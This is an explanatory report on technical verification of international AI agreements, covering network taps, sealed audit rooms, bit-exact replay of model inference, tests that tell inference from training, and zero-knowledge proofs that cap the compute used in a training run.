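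### Collect everything, judge a little

The taps see all the traffic, including customers' conversations, so they have to be very simple. Cankaya wants them to have fixed circuits and no software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit and makes them easier to check. Judging whether a conversation broke a treaty takes a much more complicated computer, which has to run large models and perhaps other AI systems that read the results. Nobody can make that computer as secure as a tap.

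Keeping the two jobs apart confines the complicated computers to one room, possibly as small as three server racks, where they receive only a sample of the traffic. Guards can protect a room that size far more strictly than a whole data centre.

It also lets the two governments apply new rules or better detection software to traffic from months earlier, as long as the operator has kept the data. Someone planning a violation would have to worry about tests that inspectors might invent later. This advantage is limited because somebody has to pay to store the traffic, and a treaty would need to specify how long to keep it.

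Sampling keeps the work manageable even in a very large data centre. Cankaya also assumes that a government would break the treaty only if it expected to go undetected. Such a government will comply if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it would gain. This reasoning works better for violations that involve many computations than for a single forbidden request.

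### Why the sealed room comes before the proof

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the audit room. The operator would prove that an approved model turned the recorded request into the recorded reply, and the inspectors' computers would not handle the data. Cankaya still treats these proofs as a fallback, to replace the room if they mature enough.

The computation that proofs require is one reason, though random sampling makes it less of a problem. zkLLM takes 803 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya applies that speed to 200,000 graphics processors handling 17 billion requests a day. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of requests.

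| Processors making proofs | Proofs a day | Share of false records that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence | Requests a day at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | above 2.7% | 460 million |
| 10 | 1,100 | above 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | 11,000 | above 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | above 0.0028% | 480,000 |

The computing is practical because a hundred processors are only 0.05% of the total. But even if no proof fails all day, nearly five million requests could have broken the rules. That might be acceptable for a limit on large-scale activity but not for a ban on helping to make weapons. The same arithmetic applies to checks in the audit room.

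FlashProve has since made proofs much faster. At 9.3 seconds per request, one H100 could produce about 9,300 proofs a day for a far larger model. However, it handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the average request on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2025 was about 6,000 tokens, including the reply.

Rounding is the harder obstacle. Proof systems calculate in whole numbers, which commercial models mostly don't use. To prove that a recorded reply is exactly right, the operator would have to reproduce every rounding step of its chips inside the proof. Cankaya calls this an open problem. The computers in the audit room can instead rerun the model in its original number format, if they can match the original result exactly.

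### Exact replay across chip generations

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

A graphics processor divides each long sum among many units that work at the same time. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch, and a different order can give a slightly different result. Many engineers treat these differences as noise, and an auditor who has to allow for noise can't always tell a small deliberate change from an innocent one.

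In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether the differences were really random. Unmodified versions of two popular programs for running language models gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever certain conditions stayed the same, even when the work moved to another card of the same type at a different cloud company. The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to whole numbers. For those models, the software let parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, and that order can't be reproduced from a record of the settings. In one case, switching to a different component of the same software solved the problem.

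An operator that wants its work to be reproducible has to record five things:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format it used;
- how it divided the work among chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- the number of requests in each batch.

Only the last normally changes while the service is running, and recording it takes one number per step.

Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips, the A100, L40, L40S and H100, which span three generations. A language model consists mainly of two alternating kinds of block. For one kind, in the model Qwen3-4B, the program predicted every value exactly on all four chips. For the other, it matched all 71 million values in a test on 4,000 tokens. It also reproduced a run through the complete model. Treaty inspectors could therefore check work done on Nvidia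 chips without owning or trusting the chips.

*EigenAI* (2026) gets exact matches with a stricter method, which requires users to fix their software versions and turn off every operation that can vary. Each honest rerun then produces identical bytes, so checking it means comparing two files. Cankaya's method should be easier to introduce because it requires only better records and leaves the operator's service unchanged.

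Imitating a chip in software is slow, but inspectors need to recheck only a sample. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, rechecking 3,200 average conversations a day would take about three server processors if the imitation added no extra work. Cankaya expects it to multiply the work by at least ten, so the real number is probably 30 processors or more. Those 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records. An audit of 32,000 very long conversations a day would need thousands of processors.

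The evidence covers only Nvidia chips, and the program imitates only models that use every parameter for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several mixture-of-experts models did give identical results when rerun on the same hardware, and Cankaya found no calculation in one such design that the program could not already imitate.

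Training is the larger gap, because it uses additional operations, some of which add numbers in an unpredictable order. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its alternatives to these operations slow the work only slightly. One critic of the draft argued online that exact replay would force operators to freeze or constantly retest their whole software system, which would drive serious work onto unmonitored machines. After hearing about these results, the critic withdrew the objection for inference but kept it for training.

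### Telling inference from training

A treaty might let countries use existing models freely but limit the training of new ones. Inspectors would then need to know which of the two a data centre is doing, preferably without reading its code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that inspectors can measure the difference, because an operator can split inference into small, separate jobs but can't split the training of a leading model that way.

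Suppose the operator freezes a copy of a model and its software and commits to both. Anyone with that copy can reproduce a reply from the user's request and a few settings. One of the paper's authors estimated in an online discussion that, besides the frozen copy, reproducing an output takes little computing and a small input, about 2 megabytes for a million tokens. The treaty could therefore set an allowance of computing and input for each job, and inspectors could check whether the frozen model reproduces a random sample of outputs from the tapped traffic within that allowance.

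A large training run would exceed the allowance for data, computing or both by a factor of at least a million. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 2 terabytes of text, a million times the 2-megabyte allowance. The author says leading models now use 30 to 100 times as many tokens.

The run exceeds the allowance even when it is divided into small steps, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, and those are not in the frozen copy. For one of the largest open models, the weights and other values needed to continue training take up 10 to 20 terabytes, 5 to 10 million times the size of a million-token input. The paper argues that even training methods designed to defeat the test could not pass it during a training run at the most advanced level.

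This test suits a treaty better than asking a person or an AI system to decide whether a program looks like training, because it relies on quantities that both sides can agree on in advance. Training and ordinary use differ so much in these quantities that the exact limits matter little. But the test is much less useful for detecting small changes to an existing model, which need far less data and computing. It also assumes that models stay fixed while people use them. If companies start selling models that keep learning from their users, a frozen copy will no longer reproduce the replies, and the treaty would have to ban such models or find another test.

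### Training at several sites

Taps are easiest to install for inference. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests without exchanging much data with other groups, so inspectors need to watch only the relatively slow cables that carry text in and out. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, so inspectors would have to tap either the cables entering and leaving the whole cluster or the much faster ones inside it. Engineers are still testing whether simple splitters work at those faster speeds.

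One reader of the draft asked whether the system would have to forbid training across several data centres, since inspectors could not be sure where the data passing between them went. The reader suggested that inspectors could monitor every site and require the hashes of data leaving one to match the hashes of data arriving at another. Cankaya replied that links between sites carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure, but that inspectors could sample them at random without the operator knowing which link they would choose. Cankaya also expected new data centres to become large enough that companies would rarely need to train across several.

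That expectation is uncertain, because researchers are also getting better at training on separate groups of machines that exchange updates only occasionally. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a supporter's account of Cankaya's proposal from August 2026, suggests that this could help inspectors. If each group works alone for long periods, inspectors could rerun one group's share of the work from its starting weights instead of borrowing the whole data centre. This is still speculative and depends on making training exactly repeatable.

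### Data centres that nobody declared

The main objection to the scheme is that a tap records only the cable it is attached to. Every declared data centre in a country could pass every check while an undeclared one trained a forbidden model. A critic of the draft concluded that the system needs at least a chip-tracking method that both governments trust. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of the proposal, as more a political matter than a technical one.

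Arms-control negotiators have long found it difficult to prove that something does not exist. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

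Daley argues that solving one problem of AI verification can make another worse. Closer inspection gives more assurance but reveals more secrets. If inspectors see less, doubts remain, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use those doubts to demand still closer inspection. Better AI tools don't remove this difficulty, because they help inspectors both find violations and infer things they were not supposed to learn.

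Cankaya's design may ease the conflict inside a declared building, since only a verdict comes out, but not in a search of the rest of the country. To look for a hidden data centre, inspectors may have to ask about military bases, intelligence agencies and power supplies, and a government could refuse for reasons unrelated to AI.

Other measures would have to cover what the taps miss:

- **Tracking chips.** The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. That concentration would help the kind of chip register Shavit proposed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats locating chips as crucial.
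- **Inspections.** In Daley's example of a treaty, a joint office compares records of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence, and asks for access to a site when they don't agree. There is a precedent for long-term inspection. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah.
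- **Intelligence.** Large data centres and their power supplies are visible, so governments can look for them without permission.
- **Whistleblowers.** The United Nations brief includes legal protection for employees who can confirm or contradict what their employers say.

None of these would find every chip. Some supporters estimate, optimistically, that unmonitored machines could be kept to about 0.1% of the world's computing power. If the world had 10 million H100s, that would be 10,000 of them. By Shavit's figures, they could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in less than two weeks. They would still fall far behind a project that used a large part of the other 99.9%, so they would be acceptable under a treaty meant to prevent one side from racing ahead, unless a model trained with that much computing were already too dangerous to exist.

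### A mismatch is not yet a violation

A failed check doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. If governments treat every mismatch as a violation, faults will soon destroy the agreement, but if they excuse too many, the checks will deter nobody. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn which faults occur naturally, then agreeing on a series of steps that reveal more and more evidence until they identify either an error or deliberate cheating. *If you can't trust, then verify* suggests that the disputed data could be examined by a computer run by a neutral third party or by a team of people in person. The draft does not work out those steps.

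Several readers doubted that any procedure would be enough, especially for rules about how people use AI. Under the proposal, AI systems in the audit room would judge whether sampled conversations broke the rules, and such systems make mistakes. If they checked 10,000 conversations a day, ten of them forbidden, and caught all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, they would raise about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. Investigating a false alarm could expose an innocent person's conversation, and after a few weeks officials might stop taking the alarms seriously. One critic pointed out that the detector's error rate limits what any later investigation can establish, whoever conducts it.

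The objection is much weaker against rules about which models may run. Those rules rest on yes-or-no checks of whether the weights match an approved commitment and whether an exact rerun reproduces the reply. Faults will still occur, but engineers can repeat the calculation and look for the cause. A first treaty would therefore do better to limit models and training than to police conversations, even though Cankaya designed the system to handle both.

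### How ready are the tools?

No one has built the complete system. *If you can't trust, then verify* says it is in "early development stages" but that most of the remaining work is engineering and needs no scientific breakthrough. Cankaya wants equipment that governments could install within weeks or months of an agreement, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The table gives the status of each part, mostly as Cankaya reports it.

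| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying network traffic | Commercial taps in stock exchanges and telephone networks | Secure installation; tests on the fastest internal cables |
| Hashing at full speed | Published circuit designs | A commercial product |
| Removing hidden information from packets | A research device built on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits and no software |
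| Sealed audit room | Similar systems for measuring nuclear warheads | A working version for AI, tested by attackers |
| Exact replay | Inference on four Nvidia chips | Training, other manufacturers and faster software |
| Blocking radio and power-line leaks | Standards for secure government rooms | Shielding cheap enough for whole data centres |

Commercial taps exist, but that is only modest evidence that the whole system would work, because most of the missing parts are those that must withstand a hostile government. A stock exchange that taps its own network, for example, doesn't expect the building's owner to attack the equipment.

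Secure enclaves are closer to general use. Ansari estimates that if a regulator required AI services to run in them, companies could comply within two to three years, because cloud providers already have the hardware. But Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust a chipmaker to resist pressure from its own government.

Political interest has grown faster than the technology. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing countries or companies to reveal their secrets. On 24 November 2026, researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere published a joint study of the subject. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, and they also examine its limits.

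Governments have not yet agreed to anything that the taps could check. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work. Network traffic would be poor evidence of compliance anyway, because it can show what a model recommended but not whether a person seriously considered the recommendation before acting on it.

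## A zero-knowledge proof for a whole training run

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of about 10^25 operations, counted over all of a model's training, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". An American executive order used a threshold of 10^26 in a similar way until a new president revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on developers to report their own totals.

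Outsiders can't easily check such a total, even if they know how many chips a developer used and for how long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the work and the software. Electricity use narrows the range but doesn't give the exact figure. The paper also warns that a limit on operations is only a rough substitute for a limit on dangerous abilities, and that it becomes easier to evade as chips and algorithms improve.

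In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that a developer could prove its total, and other facts about a training run, without showing anyone the data, the weights or the model's architecture. Nobody has built the system, but they estimate that it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

### Why the idea looked impractical

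Shavit, who proposed the chip snapshots described earlier, wrote in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. Peigné and colleagues report that Baker's team later estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times the training itself and expected the proofs to reveal the model's architecture. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

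Peigné and colleagues blame two features of earlier systems. One is that they prove computations on a whole-number version of the model. A company that uses a model to answer questions can serve that version, but the proof doesn't help a developer that has already trained a model in the usual way, because it would describe a different training run.

Earlier systems tried to prove everything. VeriLoRA, one of the most advanced, can prove one step of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds, but only a small add-on to the model changes during that step. At the same speed, 100,000 steps would take about 290 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a developer can fold the proofs of separate steps into one certificate for a whole run, but must still produce each proof. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to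 prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state forward from each step to the next.

### Fixing the run before it starts

In the new design, the chips train the model in their usual number format and hash their results as they go. The developer later proves only the parts an auditor asks about. Before training, it publishes

h = H( H(architecture) ∥ root(dataset) ∥ root(initial weights) )

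where H is a hash function, ∥ means that the values are joined end to end, and each root is the top of a Merkle tree. "Architecture" is shorthand for a private specification of one complete training step. It covers the model's layers, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the order of the data and the seeds for any random choices. The formula has no separate random number to stop people from guessing the specification, but long, secret seeds would do the same job.

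The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor also makes a commitment before training, to a secret random value.
2. At every step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results in each layer. The developer publishes the roots in a chain, so that it can't change an earlier entry unnoticed.
3. Equipment on the network hashes the traffic between servers.
4. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry, which freezes the chain, and then opens the random value. That value determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer has to prove.
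5. The developer reruns those parts and feeds the results to a proving program. The program checks them against the published roots, the network record and the rules of arithmetic.
6. The auditor checks a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

The auditor's commitment prevents the developer from finding out during training which steps the auditor has selected, and it prevents the auditor from changing that selection after looking at the record.

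Without the network record, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place. The record can come from a network tap that belongs to the auditor, or from network cards that run signed software. The cards would be quicker to introduce, but the auditor would have to trust their manufacturer. Nobody has to store the traffic, because the training is exactly repeatable and the developer can regenerate the traffic for any step. By Baker and colleagues' figures, the traffic at each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

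The auditor never sees the specification, so a developer might hide something in it. Baker and colleagues describe training code that skips its supposed calculation and copies in finished weights hidden in the data. In Peigné and colleagues' design, the proving program is public and accepts only a fixed list of operations, so the developer would have to build any trick out of ordinary training steps.

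### Checking the chip's own rounding

The proving program takes the developer's results as unconfirmed "hints" and tests a sample of them, rather than repeating the training. To test one multiplication and addition, it splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then checks with about 90 small equations that the chip rounded correctly. These tests make up more than 99% of the proving work.

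zkLLM and similar systems check a whole table of results at once by multiplying it by a random column of numbers. That shortcut fails here because the two sides of the comparison round differently, and an honest developer would fail the test. The auditor has to pick individual results instead. Peigné and colleagues suggest 4,605 from each multiplication of two matrices, which leaves a chance of about 10^−20 of missing an error that affects 1% of the results.

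The worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. A typical multiplication in it produces 2,048 × 16,384 results, or about 33.5 million, so the auditor checks one in 7,300.

### From the first step to a running total

The developer makes three types of proof. A *genesis proof* comes before the main run. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer trains the model on them for one step and proves the result. This shows that the specification describes a program that runs on the developer's chips.

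An *in-training step proof* does the same for any later step, or for part of one. Each layer's output root must match the next layer's input root, and the weights at the end of a step must follow from those at the start.

An *ex-ante attestation* turns a legal limit into a condition on the run. The developer commits at the start to a maximum number of operations, F_max, and every step proof carries a running total:

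F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, where F(t) ≤ F_max

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If the run were divided into 100,000 equal steps, each would take about 3.8 × 10^20 operations. If the developer had committed to a maximum of 10^25 operations, it could have produced valid proofs only up to step 26,315. Keeping a running total and comparing it with the limit takes almost no extra proving work.

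The same method could support a claim that the run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the training data. After training, the developer could also prove the model's score on a public benchmark. Liang and colleagues' certificate can do something similar for a finished model, but it can't show how much computing the training used.

A false total is easier to catch than most other violations. If the model is wider than declared, its weights form a tree of the wrong shape, and the first opening fails. If the run has extra steps, the network equipment records more exchanges between servers than the developer declared. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, Q random checks of the inputs expose it with probability

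1 − α^(−Q)

Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that used ten times the declared data. The same chance takes seven checks if the developer used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more. Peigné and colleagues estimate that an audit of only the total would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

### Eighty-one terabytes for 100 steps

To rerun a step, the developer needs the weights from that point. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy for each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. That is a modest amount of storage for a company with a cluster this size.

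The paper's figures imply that a step takes between one and about 20 seconds, so copies of the weights from the last 100 steps would cover between the last two minutes and a little over the last half hour of the run. Proving a full step would take much longer, seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors. An auditor who waits until the end of the run to choose the steps, as in the procedure above, will mostly choose steps whose weights the developer has already deleted.

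The developer could keep every copy, which would take 81,000 terabytes for 100,000 steps. It could also save occasional checkpoints and retrain from the nearest one to recover the exact weights. Or the auditor could divide the run into short windows and announce which steps it will check in each one before the developer deletes anything. Peigné and colleagues discuss all three options but have not worked out full security guarantees for the windows. In every version, a developer that can't open a chosen step fails the audit, because otherwise it could delete records it didn't want checked.

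The 81 terabytes also cover only the weights. To check how a step changed them, the developer needs the optimiser state as well, which it would have to save or recreate.

### Where the 2% to 10% comes from

| Item | Estimated cost for a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Tests on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Projection for faster software than the version tested |
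| Producing proofs | $0.3 million | Assumed proving speed and a sample set of challenges |
| Storing weights | Under $0.1 million | Calculation |

Most of the money goes on making the computation repeatable to the last bit. Fixing the order of every addition makes parts of a chip wait for others. On eight H100s, Peigné and colleagues found that this slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. The delay roughly doubles when sequence length doubles, so the cost of training on much longer sequences could be well above the estimate unless the software improves.

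The tests also divided the model among chips in a simple way. Large runs usually split individual multiplications across the chips in a server as well. The settings that make this repeatable cut the speed of communication between those chips by 64% or more, which might make each step another 6% to 10% longer. Peigné and colleagues leave this delay out of the total. They expect custom software to remove most of it, and think it may be small in practice because chips can calculate while they communicate.

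DeepSeek's experience, mentioned earlier, suggests that the overhead of repeatable training is manageable. A participant in an online discussion of AI verification said that another company, Thinking Machines, reports a 5% slowdown. Both companies reportedly train their production models this way.

The figure for proofs is low because the auditor checks very little. It assumes the following challenges over a run of 100,000 steps:

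| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 processors | Cost of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

Training costs about $1,000 per step in this example, so proving a full step costs 14 times as much as running it, even though the proof samples only a tiny share of the results. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion.

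The estimate for a "full step" assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations would process about 156 million tokens in each of its 100,000 steps, so the $14,000 proof would cover about 0.001% of a step's data. Most of the improvement on the 500,000-fold estimate seems to come from proving less rather than from making proofs cheaper.

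### One false step in a hundred thousand

That is a reasonable tradeoff for catching widespread cheating. But if only one of the 100,000 steps is false, an auditor who examines 1,000 of them has a 1% chance of choosing it. Peigné and colleagues accept this and describe the system as "detection-grade".

A single false step can matter for a limit on computing, even though it hardly changes the running total. Baker and colleagues warn that a record could join pieces of different training runs. Every step on either side of the join would be genuine, and random sampling is unlikely to land on the join itself. The running total would then leave out any computing behind the weights brought in at that point. They suggest adding quick tests of every part of the record, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

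The start of the run has a similar gap. The genesis proof shows that training began from the committed weights, but not that those weights were random. If they came from an already trained model, the total would leave out the computing used to train it. Shavit's proposal deals with this by generating the initial weights from a public seed, and Peigné and colleagues list proof of the weights' origin as a later addition. Until they add it, their system can show how much computing a declared run used, but not the model's total, which is what the European threshold counts.

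Honest developers could also fail an exact check, because chips occasionally make undetected errors. Peigné and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. At those rates, a run of 10 million processor-hours would contain about 100 to 1,000 errors, any of which could make the check fail. Auditors don't yet have a reliable way to tell a chip error from a deliberate change.

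### Most leading models fall outside it

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, not mixtures of experts, the type most leading models now use. In a mixture of experts, a router chooses which experts to use as training runs, so the specification can't list every calculation in advance. The developer would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove that each was correct.

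This looks like the easier of the two big gaps, since FlashProve already proves a router's choices when a model answers a question. Peigné and colleagues expect a training step of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, to take much less computation to prove than a step of a dense model of the same size.

Reinforcement learning is harder, because the developer can't commit at the start to examples the model hasn't generated yet. It would have to commit to the random seeds used to generate them and prove that the model generated them in its state at that point in training. If a second model grades the answers, that model's training needs a proof too. Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked with a fixed rule.

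This gap probably matters more for the law than the one for mixtures of experts. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their best models, and the European threshold applies to training as a whole. Even a perfect proof that pre-training took 8 × 10^24 operations would not show that the finished model's total was below 10^25.

The network equipment also captures only traffic between servers. Chips inside the same server, typically eight of them, exchange data over faster links, and for those exchanges the auditor has only the developer's hashes. Baker and colleagues say that tapping those links would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the industry. Secure features on the chips might provide the missing record, but today's versions lack the necessary speed and access, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current secure enclaves as generally unsuited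 to training the largest models. This gap is most serious for a treaty between rivals, whose inspectors can't take the developer's hashes on trust. Like every method that examines declared work, the proofs also don't cover undeclared data centres.

### Thirteen problems in 36 months

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029. They compare this with six to ten years for special verification chips. Their paper lists thirteen open problems, including the gaps for mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning, training across several sites and traffic inside servers. They say the schedule depends most on three others:

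- faster software for the part of training that repeatability slows most, with a target of less than 5% extra time;
- a standard way to match the bytes on a network cable to the numbers the developer committed to;
- a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to change each weight.

They call the third their highest risk. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the number format that chips use. The first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If they hit a fundamental obstacle there, they would have to redesign the system.

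The equations that describe a chip's rounding are another source of risk. Each type of chip rounds differently and currently needs its own hand-written set. A participant in the same online discussion pointed out that proof systems have a history of missing equations, which let a prover "prove" false statements without anyone noticing.

One of the three researchers later applied for about $8,000 a month to continue the work, in Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols for proving properties of AI* (2026), and a grantmaker approved the application. The first goal is to prove limits on the computing used in pre-training. The researcher thinks the project is most likely to fail because every method it finds is either too expensive or open to attack. In that case, the researcher hopes to map the trade-off between cost and security, and perhaps to prove that some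 combinations are impossible.
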